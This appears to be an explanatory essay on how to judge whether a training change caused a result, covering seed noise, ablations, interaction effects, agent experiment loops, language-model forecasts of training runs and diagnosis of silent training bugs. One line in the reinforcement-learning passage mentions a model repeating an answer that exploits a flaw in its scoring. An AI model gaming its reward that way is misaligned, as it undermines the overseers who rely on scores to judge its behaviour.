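# How well language models infer why a training change altered the results

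## What it takes to say that a training change caused a result

Causal attribution in model training means identifying what produced a result, as opposed to what merely accompanied it. When a team changes how it trains a model and the model gets better or worse, somebody has to decide whether the change was responsible. People used to make nearly all of these judgements, but language models now make a growing number of them because they read training code, launch runs and choose what to try next. Judging how well they do it requires a standard for correct attribution, and most of that standard comes from the study of cause and effect in statistics and the social sciences.

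A language model learns by predicting text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts. Validation loss is the same measure on text outside the training data. The optimiser is the rule that computes each adjustment, and the learning rate scales the adjustment's size. Warm-up is an initial period of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value.

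### The effect of a training change

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat the search for better models as a problem of causal inference. A training recipe, in their usage, is everything controllable that determines a training run: architecture, data, optimiser, schedule, code, random seed. A training change alters the recipe, and the outcome is whatever quantity one wants to explain, such as validation loss or a benchmark score. The causal effect of the change on that outcome is then

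effect = E[Y(with) − Y(without)]

where Y(with) is the outcome of the recipe with the change, Y(without) is the outcome of the recipe without it, and everything else stays fixed. E stands for the expected value, in practice the average over random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random generator behind a run, and it settles the model's initial parameters and the order in which the data arrive. König and colleagues count it as part of the recipe because nobody can reproduce one particular run without it. But a change that helped only under seed 17 would be of no use to anyone, so the effect has to be an average.

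Nobody observes that average directly, because a team sees only one run or a few, and the same recipe ends at a slightly different loss under another seed. This variation is called seed noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines it as the standard deviation of final scores across runs that differ only in seed, after averaging the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) within each run.

The straightforward way to estimate a change's effect is to train many models with it and many without, then compare the average results. This is far too expensive for the largest models, so developers run ablations instead. Strictly, an ablation removes or reverts one component to measure what it contributed, but practitioners use the word for almost any small controlled comparison. Even ablations are expensive. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company built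 its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, reports 161,280 GPU hours for ablations and debugging, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

Most ablations therefore use a proxy, either a smaller model or a shorter run. A well-controlled proxy experiment measures a causal effect, but only for the proxy's recipe. König and colleagues point out that more proxy runs cannot show whether the effect holds at full scale, which can only be tested by training something larger. Sometimes it does hold. They cite the developers of one 67-billion-parameter model, who accurately predicted its performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute. In other cases the effect shrinks. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared newer optimisers with a well-tuned AdamW, the standard choice. They found that the best of them trained about 1.4 times as fast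 as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

Hugging Face's rule of thumb is that a change which hurts at small scale is safe to discard, while one that helps needs a longer test. But small-scale failures are probably less reliable evidence than this rule implies. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The stricter version gave worse results at one common learning rate but better results at a slightly higher one, so a team that tested only the lower rate would have wrongly discarded it.

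### Seeing, intervening, and asking what would have happened

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels, and information from a lower level cannot answer a question from a higher one. The lowest level, association, concerns how likely Y is when one observes X. For example, a survey of published models might show that those with newer architectures score higher, but this would not establish whether the architecture contributed to the higher scores. König and colleagues name calendar time as a confounder, a factor that influences both whether the change is present and the outcome. Later models tend to have newer architectures, and their developers have also tuned the training data more closely to the benchmarks.

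Intervention means setting X on purpose and observing Y, which Pearl writes as P(y | do(x)). Training the same recipe with and without the new architecture is an intervention. The experimenter chooses which model gets the change, so whether a model has it no longer depends on the year.

Counterfactual questions are one level above questions about interventions. An example is whether a run that ended badly would have ended well without the change. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) explains that questions about interventions are usually about the future, while counterfactual ones are about events that have already happened. Predicting what a longer warm-up will do is therefore a different task from diagnosing a finished run, which requires reasoning about the past.

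Pearl argues that experiments alone cannot settle counterfactuals because a doctor cannot take patients who received a drug and run them again without it. Anyone can rerun training with the old code and the same seed, but this helps less than it seems to. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the noise in a 300-million-parameter model's loss, using five runs per setting. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the data order was fixed, and 0.0072 when only the initial parameters were fixed. A small disturbance early in training is enough to bring back most of the variation, and a training change is itself a disturbance. So a rerun with the old recipe and seed is probably closer to a run with a new seed than to the same run minus the change, and one pair of runs with matching seeds deserves little more trust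 than any other pair.

### Knowing that a change helped and knowing why

Comparing training runs with and without a change can show that the change helped without showing why. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training, is the standard example. Its inventors said in 2015 that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the drift in the inputs that each layer receives as the layers before it learn. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) called the technique's effectiveness indisputable but questioned this explanation, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says the original account does not seem valid. The technique remained widely used despite these doubts. Nearly everyone also uses warm-up, yet Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, still describe its theoretical foundations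 as poorly understood before offering their own account.

Pearl calls the question of mechanism "mediation", meaning how much of X's effect on Y passes through some intermediate Z. Switching X on and off can't answer this question alone, because every proposed Z may be consistent with the same difference in Y.

This matters in practice because the mechanism behind an effect determines where else the effect will occur. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a dispute over reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for its answers. Random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already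 seen the benchmark's problems. When shown the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this second explanation and reports that on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave consistent gains. Others credit the strength of the starting model, and the question is still open. Under all of these explanations, random rewards did raise this score. But someone who concluded that random rewards teach mathematics would have expected gains on Llama models too, and those improved little or got worse.

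### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a small language model once with its usual recipe, once with a longer warm-up, once with a new optimiser, and once with both changes. The results of earlier baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.004 across seeds.

| Validation loss (invented) | Usual warm-up | Longer warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Usual optimiser | 3.280 | 3.279 |
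| New optimiser | 3.290 | 3.262 |

Suppose the team had run only the baseline and the version with both the new optimiser and the longer warm-up. The loss fell by 0.018. Both runs are noisy, so the standard error of their difference is 0.004 × √2, or about 0.0057. The gain is about 3.2 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. The two changes together helped, but this comparison can't show how much each contributed. The report credits the optimiser because a new optimiser sounds like a bigger change than a longer warm-up.

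The other two runs show why that is wrong. The new optimiser raises the loss by 0.010 under the usual warm-up and lowers it by 0.017 under the longer one, so it has no single effect to report. Crediting the warm-up alone is also wrong, since the longer warm-up lowers the loss by 0.001 with the old optimiser and by 0.028 with the new one. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether another is present. If the two effects simply added up, the combined run would have had a loss of 3.289, which is 0.027 higher than its actual loss. That gap is calculated from four noisy runs, so its standard error is 0.008, and the gap is about 3.4 standard errors. The evidence that the new optimiser hurts by itself is weaker, at 1.8 standard errors, and a careful team would repeat those two runs before reporting it. With five seeds for each, a difference of 0.010 would be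 about four standard errors.

The noise level is realistic. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found a seed standard deviation of 0.0027 for a 50-million-parameter model, and the 300-million-parameter model mentioned above, which had very little data, showed 0.0082. The interaction is plausible too. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) found that warm-up mainly helps by letting a network tolerate larger learning rates, so an optimiser that takes larger steps might well need more warm-up. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists warm-up length among the settings that must be tuned for a fair comparison and warns against reusing AdamW's settings unchanged for a new optimiser.

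### How attributions fail

The optimiser report went wrong because two changes were made at once. An attribution can also fail because the difference was noise, a bug produced it, or the evaluation changed along with the model. Even when the change had a real effect, the explanation of how it works can be wrong, as happened with batch normalisation.

Noise is the easiest of these to check, but people still skip it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges that the project had been ranking recipes on the assumption that running one twice would return the same score, and had never tested this. Rerunning one recipe with new seeds shows how much scores vary when only the seed changes, and any claimed effect has to stand out from that variation. Benchmark evaluation adds more noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) repeated the evaluations of nine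 finished models with 20 different seeds, without changing the models, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests has only 30 questions, so a single lucky answer raises the score by about three points.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticised authors for bundling many tweaks without proper ablations when sometimes just one of them is responsible for the gain. Bundled changes don't always appear in the code. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW baseline made training up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for many new optimisers over it. Researchers who tune their own optimiser carefully but use the baseline's existing settings have changed both the optimiser and the effort spent on tuning. Hugging Face advises changing one variable at a time, then combining the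 changes that worked and testing again. This advice has a limit, since in the worked example a team that combined only the changes that worked alone would never try the new optimiser with the longer warm-up.

Another example from Hugging Face is a bug in the training of SmolLM3. About a trillion words and word-pieces into training, the model was scoring below a predecessor barely half its size, although its loss curve looked healthy. The new architecture and the new data were likely causes, but both had passed their ablations. Nobody had tested tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer across several processors. The team located the cause by training a smaller model with and without it, and the version with it did worse. They then found the mechanism by reading the code. Every processor in a group had started from the same random seed, so parts of the model that should have started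 out independent were correlated. With separate seeds, the two versions matched. The earlier ablations at full model size had all used tensor parallelism, so the bug affected both sides of every comparison and cancelled out.

An evaluation can change even when the benchmark stays the same. Changing the tokeniser, which splits text into pieces, makes losses before and after the change incomparable because the model is predicting different pieces. The timing of a comparison also matters. Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of two optimisers flip as the learning rate decayed towards the end of training, so comparing optimisers halfway through can give the wrong final ranking.

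### Agents and experiment loops

An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to edit a training script, launch the run and read the log. In an experiment loop, the agent runs a repeated cycle of experiments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the agent proposes a modification, runs it for a fixed number of minutes and reads the validation metric. The agent keeps the change if the metric improved and reverts it if not, then writes down its reasoning and starts again. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) restricts its agent to one experiment at a time, on the grounds that parallel runs dilute the causal signal from each change.

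Each decision to keep or revert a change is a small causal attribution, and later attempts build on it. Suppose such a loop works on the invented example. If it tries the longer warm-up first, the score falls from 3.280 to 3.279, and it keeps the change even though the difference is far inside the noise. It then adds the new optimiser, reaches 3.262, and logs the optimiser as a gain of 0.017. If it tries the optimiser first, the score rises to 3.290, so it reverts the change and logs that the optimiser hurt. It then tries the warm-up and stops at 3.279. Both times, the loop changes one thing at a time and reads every score correctly. A sensible rule of keeping only gains larger than the noise would have rejected the warm-up too, and the loop would not have reached 3.262 in either order.

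## Predicting what a training change will do

In the invented example, an agent that knew new optimisers often need a longer warm-up could have tried both changes together, instead of depending on the order in which it tested them. The text used to train language models includes much of what people have written about training, so the models probably have some of this knowledge. Researchers were arguing about whether such knowledge is more than repetition of that text well before anyone tested it on training runs.

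### Recall or inference

In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues reported strong results for language models on familiar cause-effect pairs. In this kind of task, a model gets only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and has to identify which one affects the other. Statistical methods for the same task use measurements of the variables.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued in *Causal Parrots* that the names are enough because the answer is already in the text. For example, an encyclopedia article on how temperature falls with altitude contains a causal fact that somebody else worked out from measurements. A system that only learns to predict text can therefore learn causal answers, which Pearl's hierarchy seems to rule out unless someone supplies causal assumptions. They call a causal model "meta" if its ordinary observations include causal facts about another system.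 They conjecture that a language model gives a right causal answer only when the fact was in its training data and reproducing it reduced the training error.

They conceded that proving this would mean tracing facts through the training data, which is close to infeasible, so they tested how well models answered instead. GPT-3 correctly answered 45% of questions about chains of the form "A causes B, B causes C". GPT-4 answered all of them correctly, though it may have seen the questions in training. On another set, which included invented things called "Quab" and "Blaong", GPT-4 answered 13 of 15 correctly, and all 15 once the prompt contained worked examples. The model can't have memorized the answers about invented things as separate facts, but it could still have learned from text that causes chain together and applied that rule. Much of the dispute depends on whether applying such a rule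 counts as reciting, which the conjecture does not settle.

Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, believed that models could answer questions using existing causal knowledge, like a combination of domain experts, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

Jin and colleagues tried to remove familiar facts from the test. Their Corr2Cause dataset, described in *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), has more than 200,000 items. Each lists correlations between lettered variables and asks whether a causal claim follows. For example, if A and C are each correlated with B but independent of each other, and no unmeasured factor is involved, then A and C must both be causes of B. According to *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), none of the 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested performed satisfactorily. Training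 on the dataset helped, but even the best of the trained models lost much of its accuracy when the researchers altered the questions. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that relabelling the variables was enough to cause such failures, and turns to models trained to reason at length before answering.

Those results describe old models. On *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for agents that analyse data, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96%, and the next three models had pass rates between 73% and 79%. So language models no longer generally fail at causal inference from data they are given. This doesn't show what they know about training changes before seeing any data.

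### Forecasting which idea will win

Asking a model about results that did not exist when it was trained rules out recall of those results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of research ideas from conference papers. The model reads a description of two methods, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and predicts which one wins on more benchmarks. All 1,585 test pairs contained at least one idea published after the knowledge cut-off of GPT-4.1, the model they mainly used.

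GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, and stronger models of that period did little better, even with a search tool that retrieved earlier papers. After fine-tuning (further training) on 6,000 older pairs of ideas, GPT-4.1 reached 77%. The researchers called the models without this fine-tuning no better than random guessing, which is slightly too harsh because they asked each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed randomly each time would have scored 25%.

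People found the task hard too. On 45 pairs from language research, majority votes of five experts were right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the fine-tuned system. Using only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 60%, two pairs short of the system. The test that best excludes leakage used 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas. The system got 21 of them right (63.6%), which is about 1.6 standard errors above 50% and so suggestive at most.

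*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat frontier models at a similar task. Both papers show that past results contain patterns that help predict new ones. But two published methods usually differ in many ways at once, so a model can pick the winner without identifying which difference matters. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also did somewhat better when the winner was the more complex or specialised idea, though it passed most of the checks for such shortcuts.

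### Changes that the curve does not show yet

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions about individual training runs rather than whole ideas, using a benchmark of 682 public runs. A model is given the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the configuration, a description and excerpts of the training code, and predicts the curve's value at eight later points. A score of 0 means its error is no lower than that from repeating the last observed value, and 1 means a perfect forecast. On pretraining runs, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70, against 0.66 for the best curve-fitting method, which uses only the numbers. On reinforcement learning runs, where rewards are noisy, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13 respectively.

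A good forecast of a smooth loss curve is weak evidence of causal knowledge, because most of the curve can be predicted from its start. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a 124-million-parameter model 72 times for 500 steps, with changes that took effect only after the first 100 steps, which were all the forecasters saw. The runs covered three learning rates, two lengths of cooldown (the final stretch in which the learning rate falls) and six seeds. In half of them, a code change froze the embeddings (the numbers that represent each word-piece inside the model) from step 150, so training no longer adjusted them.

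The forecasters predicted which of two runs would end with the lower loss. Given both configurations and a description of each run, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were right on all 36 pairs that differed only in the freeze. Picking the run that was ahead at step 100 gave the right answer 46% of the time.

The perfect score may not reflect knowledge of what freezing does, because freezing raised the final loss in every pair. A rule that any described change hurts would also have scored 36 out of 36. Most changes to a well-tuned recipe make it worse, and a model might have learned only that. When the task was to pick the best run from each group of twelve, the rule did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding the runs with the described change and then picking the current leader gave a final loss that averaged 0.015 nats (the unit of loss) above the best run's, compared with 0.027 for GPT-5.6 Sol's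 forecasts.

To separate the two explanations, Zhao and colleagues needed a change that helps. They tried eight candidates, but none lowered the loss by the margin they had set in advance, so they created one by imposing a handicap and then removing it. In half of the runs in a new 72-run sweep, they froze the embeddings at step 50, and in half of these they unfroze them at step 150. Paired runs with and without the unfreezing have nearly the same curve up to step 100, and unfreezing then lowers the final loss by 0.15 to 0.21 nats. The remaining runs repeated the original comparison, in which freezing at step 150 raised the loss by 0.10 to 0.16 nats. Because there are 18 pairs of each kind, always predicting that the described change hurts earns exactly half the possible score, as does always predicting that it helps.

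| How the choice is made | Freeze or leave alone (freezing hurts) | Release or keep frozen (releasing helps) | Late freeze or late release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower loss at step 100 | 53% | 56% | 0% |
| Rule: described changes hurt | 100% | 0% | – |
| Rule: described changes help | 0% | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, curves and configurations | 50% | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with descriptions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
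| Claude Opus 5, curves and configurations | 56% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, with descriptions | 100% | 94% | 100% |

The last column compares a run that froze its embeddings at step 150 with one that unfroze them at that step. The run that unfroze them was behind at step 100 but finished ahead in all 18 pairs. Both models chose wrongly every time without the descriptions and correctly every time with them.

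Only one run in each pair had a sentence describing a change, so a model might also have reacted to the presence of that sentence. The researchers therefore added a placebo sentence to the unchanged run, so that both descriptions mentioned a change. GPT-5.6 Sol still got 35 of 36 pairs right and Claude Opus 5 got all 36, so the answers depended on the content of the descriptions.

The result is convincing for what it covers, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge is one mechanism in two directions, with large effects, on one model. Someone could also get every pair right, including the ones where the trailing run wins, by knowing only that a model usually ends up better the longer all of its parameters train.

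The cooldown pairs from the earlier sweep give some idea of how well the models predict small effects. The longer cooldown lowered the final loss by only 0.011 nats on average, less than twice the seed noise. On the 33 pairs with a large enough difference to score, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time with descriptions and GPT-5.6 Sol 45%. With only curves and configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 24%, well below chance, because it predicted that the longer cooldown would make the result worse. On 24 groups of real pretraining and fine-tuning runs, following either model's pairwise judgements was not significantly better than keeping the run that was already ahead, but there was little to gain because the early leader usually won.

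### Whether experience transfers

Examples of similar runs improved the forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues added the full curves of three related runs to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves fell by 39%. Letting the models work as agents, with the files and a Python sandbox, made little difference.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, studied this kind of experience more systematically, and without showing the model any of the new run's curve. A research environment E fixes a reference model, its data, its budget and the evaluation. An intervention a is a concrete change to that reference, possibly made of several edits. Running it gives a gain g, the improvement in score over the reference. The language model M also receives a history H of earlier environments, interventions and gains, and it predicts

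ĝ = M(E, a, H) ≈ median of g over repeated runs of a in E

This is close to the previous section's definition of a training change's effect, but uses the median instead of the average. Wang and colleagues collected 2,653 records from nine environments, using almost 172,000 GPU hours. They ran the experiments themselves, so no model could have had access to the results.

Claude Opus 5 ranked interventions far better than chance without records of earlier results. Across five small pretraining environments, its rank correlation with the measured gains averaged 0.63, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is an unrelated one. This is probably the cleanest available measurement of how well a model can predict these effects before seeing any results. But the correlation depends heavily on the model. In one environment, thirteen models without records ranged from 0.62 down to −0.36, which is worse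 than a random ordering.

Records from the same environment raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77 over five environments that included post-training and inference. Records from only the other four pretraining environments, excluding the tested interventions and their near-duplicates, produced a smaller gain, from 0.63 to 0.73. This gain was larger than the statistical uncertainty in three of the five target environments.

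Transfer improved the predicted order of the results more than their predicted sizes. The average error fell by only about 7%, and in one environment it rose. In four of the five environments, the error was still around 0.008 or 0.009 bits per byte (a loss measure that does not depend on the tokeniser), while repeated runs of the reference varied by 0.003 to 0.006. A forecast like this can separate large gains from large losses, but it is too imprecise to show whether a small change will help.

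Ordering is still useful for choosing which experiments to run. When the model selected three of sixteen candidates, giving it records from other environments halved its average shortfall from the best candidate. Scoring all sixteen cost about $6, while the computing for a typical experiment cost roughly $127. Adding records helped more than adding reasoning. In one environment, raising Claude Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest effort setting increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89.

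One case shows why transfer requires more than matching similar changes. Adopting Muon, a newer optimiser, had mostly helped in the source environments. A simple statistical method that averages the results of the most similar past interventions therefore predicted that a Muon variant would improve the Nanochat environment by 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat's reference recipe already used Muon, and the variant worsened the score by 0.036. The language model, given no records, had predicted that the score would worsen by 0.035. Over all five targets the statistical method's correlation was only 0.36, so records from other environments were useful only to a forecaster that could take the target's recipe into account. Wang and colleagues tested transfer only among small models trained to predict the next word-piece, and it may be weaker between less similar environments.

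### Whether explanations improve the forecast

Research agents usually explain why a proposed change should work. If the explanation captures a real mechanism, it ought to help someone predict the result. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, turned this into a measurement. A forecaster predicts the same experiment from three different inputs. The description, D, contains the current state of the experiment and the planned change. The matched input, M, adds the agent's explanation for this case. The donor input, S, adds an explanation written for another case. If R is the average forecast error under each input, then

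gain over the description = R(D) − R(M)

gain over a borrowed explanation = R(S) − R(M)

An explanation counts as predictive when it leads to better forecasts than both the description alone and a borrowed explanation. The first comparison is needed because the description may already be enough for a good forecast. The second shows whether any gain comes from the explanation's content or just from having more text to read.

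They applied this to 336 planned experiments: 120 on synthetic learning problems, 72 on predicting the activity of molecules (the Tox21 dataset) and 144 on tabular data from the OpenML collection. The models trained were small and conventional, so the results are only indirect evidence about language-model training. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced the explanations and the main forecasts.

Credit remained unconfirmed in all three settings. On Tox21, the average error was 0.0206 from the description alone, 0.0204 with the matched explanation and 0.0202 with a borrowed one. Repeated forecasts of the same experiment differed by 64% less with the matched explanation and by 59% less with the borrowed one. The explanations therefore made the forecaster more consistent but not more accurate, so agreement between repeated forecasts would have been a misleading sign of reliability.

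To find out which part of an explanation had this effect, Ning and colleagues ran a follow-up on Tox21 with the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, combining numerical targets and mechanism text from different cases. Numbers alone reduced the disagreement between repeated forecasts, though this result was exploratory and barely distinguishable from zero. A shared number can bring forecasts closer together even if it is wrong. With the numbers held fixed, replacing a case's mechanism text with text from another case made no detectable difference to accuracy. All seven versions with some explanation had a slightly higher error than the plain description.

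Explanations that stated a direction also nearly always predicted improvement, as 109 of 111 did in the synthetic setting. Those 111 were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for always predicting improvement.

This result does not prove that explanations are useless, for two reasons. For Tox21 and OpenML, the borrowed explanation came from the same task and the same change under a different seed, so it was often nearly as appropriate as the original. On OpenML, the forecaster was also no better than a constant prediction of no change, even without an explanation. But the method can detect a useful explanation. In a control with 40 artificial tasks, the researchers wrote notes stating the true form of the relationship in the data, which largely determines whether adding squared features will help. These notes reduced the average error from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points, while false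 notes raised it to 8.2. So the forecaster could use a correct mechanism, but the agent's own explanations seldom gave it a usable one.

### What a correct forecast is evidence of

The strictest form of the causal-parrot conjecture, in which every right answer reproduces a fact from the training data, is hard to maintain. Zhao, Wang and their colleagues used results from runs that they had only just trained, and the models often predicted them correctly. This doesn't rule out a looser version, in which a model could have read, for example, that frozen parameters stop learning and applied this to a new case. Applying rules in this way may be good enough for practical purposes, since a person who predicts the effect of a familiar change also relies mostly on rules learned elsewhere.

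However, models often do well on one question about a training change and badly on a closely related one. Zhao and colleagues showed models two finished curves and two anonymised configurations, and asked which configuration had produced which curve. The strongest models were right 82% to 86% of the time. When the researchers instead inferred the matches from the same models' forecasts, accuracy was near chance. In the cooldown test, Claude Opus 5 chose the better run in 12 of 13 pairs when it was given the curves and configurations and asked directly, but its separate forecasts for the same runs gave the right order only 42% of the time. A forecaster that understood how training works should give consistent answers to both questions.

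Knowing about a real mechanism can even make a forecast worse. Some fine-tuning runs in the benchmark pass over their data several times, which lets a model memorise it and lowers the training loss. Given only the loss curve, Claude Opus 5 predicted about two thirds of the actual decline. When the prompt also included the number of passes, it typically predicted 2.7 times the actual decline, and 43 of its 47 explanations mentioned memorisation or overfitting. Memorisation does lower the loss, but the model had no good estimate of how much it would do so in these runs.

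Harder tests would use components that nobody has written about, or worlds with meaningless variable names, where a model has to learn the effects from experiments. Even a perfect score on those tests would show only that the model can predict what a change will do, while diagnosis requires working back from a result to its cause. A model that correctly expects frozen embeddings to raise the loss may blame them for any bad run that has them, even one that failed because of a data bug. The better the model's general knowledge is, the more plausible its wrong diagnosis will sound.

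## Diagnosing a training result from code, logs and metrics

To decide whether frozen embeddings or a data bug caused a bad run, an agent has to compare the two explanations. For two possible causes A and B and a piece of evidence e, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | e) / P(B | e) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(e | A) / P(e | B))

The left side is how many times more likely A is than B after seeing e. P(A) / P(B) is the same comparison before seeing e, and the last factor compares how well the two causes predict e. If A and B predict e equally well, e leaves their odds unchanged, even when A explains it perfectly.

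### What the records can show

An agent that investigates a finished run usually has the code before and after the change, the configuration, the logged metrics and sometimes the checkpoints. The code diff is a natural place to start because it is quick to read and lists every edit to the repository, but it omits changes made elsewhere, such as a new library version. The configuration records the settings that the team asked for, which the program may have ignored or misread. Checkpoints are more direct evidence of what happened. An agent can compare the weights at the start of a run with the weights that the run should have loaded, without doing any training.

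Logged metrics are more ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, teams watch the reward and the entropy, which measures how varied the model's outputs are. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that similar changes in either can have different causes, and that a fault in one component may become visible only through its effect on another. Falling entropy, for example, might mean that the model has settled on good answers or that it keeps repeating one answer that exploits a flaw in the scoring, so an agent can't work out what to change from the fall alone.

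Software engineers have trained classifiers to recognise faults from a run's metrics. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) warns that each program leaves characteristic patterns in its metrics, so a classifier can learn to recognise the program instead of the fault. Such a classifier will score well if the same programs appear in its training and test data, but may fail on a new program. Few studies of learned classifiers test for this by keeping whole programs out of training. Similarly, a language model that has often read about one kind of bug in one kind of script could guess that bug because it recognises the kind of script.

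*MLToolBench* (2026) tries to give agents better evidence by adding 67 diagnostic tools to an existing set of machine-learning tasks. The tools do things like check the balance of labels or detect a plateau in a training curve. The designers examined failed attempts, worked out what evidence the agent had lacked, built a tool to supply it and reran the original task. They kept the tool if the failure went away. Rerunning the task is a sensible test, but agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so one success would be weak evidence that the tool made the difference. Better evidence also helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) reports that agents diagnosing faults in cloud systems sometimes found the right evidence but misread it.

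### How a faulty run can have a healthy loss curve

Many training faults don't cause a crash that would reveal them. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) cites a study of 1,000 bugs in deep-learning frameworks, in which 24.3% produced incorrect results without crashing. Amazon uses the Plumbline system to check whether training is correct, and a coding agent operates it under human supervision. In September and October 2026, the agent tested five released models on three training frameworks, the software that spreads a run over many processors. It found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent, meaning that the run raised no error and its loss still fell.

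A falling loss shows that the model is getting better at predicting the text it receives, but that text may be wrong, and so may the weights that the run started from. The loss is nearly as likely to fall with many of these faults as without them, so a falling loss is poor evidence that they are absent.

| Silent fault found with Plumbline | Effect on training | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The loss for GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply | The run did not train the model to stop | Fell as usual |
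| Loading gpt-oss-20b transposed a matrix in each of its 32 experts (parallel sub-networks) | Training started from a damaged model | Started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell |
| AdamW updated weights stored in a 16-bit format at a very low learning rate | 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed kept their value | Looked normal |
| The optimiser of GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count when a run resumed | Training continued from a different state | Up to 3.7% away from that of an uninterrupted run |

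Two of these faults were visible in the loss. A starting loss of 17.08 is far too high for a trained model, and repeated uninterrupted runs of GLM-5.3-Flash differed by at most 0.02%, so 3.7% was far outside the noise. Someone who knew the expected values would have noticed both, but a person or model looking only at the shape of the curve would probably have missed them. The missing stop token is harder to detect, because the loss covers only the tokens that the code selects, and the loss on those tokens looked normal.

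Checks that compare one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Checks on whole runs were the first to find 21 problems, only one of them silent. The results differ partly because some of the component checks come earlier in the process and the whole-run checks test only whether a run follows its recipe and trains stably. The run with the transposed matrices passed because no rule covered the value of its loss. Still, at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the whole-run checks, so doing the whole-run checks first would not have caught those 16.

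The reference has to come from outside the code under test. If two runs share a faulty component, comparing them may show no difference, as happened with the tensor-parallelism bug in SmolLM3. Plumbline's check of a single training step therefore uses the model's own published implementation. It compares gradients, the quantities from which the optimiser computes each adjustment. For one component of the model, let g be the gradient from the training framework and g_ref the gradient from the reference. The relative error is

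s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a list of numbers. The component fails if

s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂)

F₁ is the difference between two runs of the unchanged recipe, and F₂ is the difference between the reference's results in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The check attributes an error to the code only if the error is well above both kinds of noise.

Wen and colleagues report that the error in steps without a known defect never exceeded 3.44 times the larger noise level, close to but below the limit of 4. In steps that had a known defect and failed, the error was at least 4.35 times that level. A step had to exceed the limit to fail, so the 4.35 figure is less informative than it looks and doesn't show how many defects stayed below the limit.

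### From the whole run to one line of code

To find out why a check or run failed, the agent in Plumbline starts with the records that the failed job wrote on every processor. It forms a hypothesis and narrows it in stages, from the whole run to a processor and a phase of training, then to a component, an operation and finally a line of code. At each stage it picks the smallest test that could reject its current hypothesis, such as a run on fewer machines or a single operation on an ordinary CPU. To confirm the cause or the fix, it reruns the failed job with one thing changed and the debugging tools off, since those tools add overhead.

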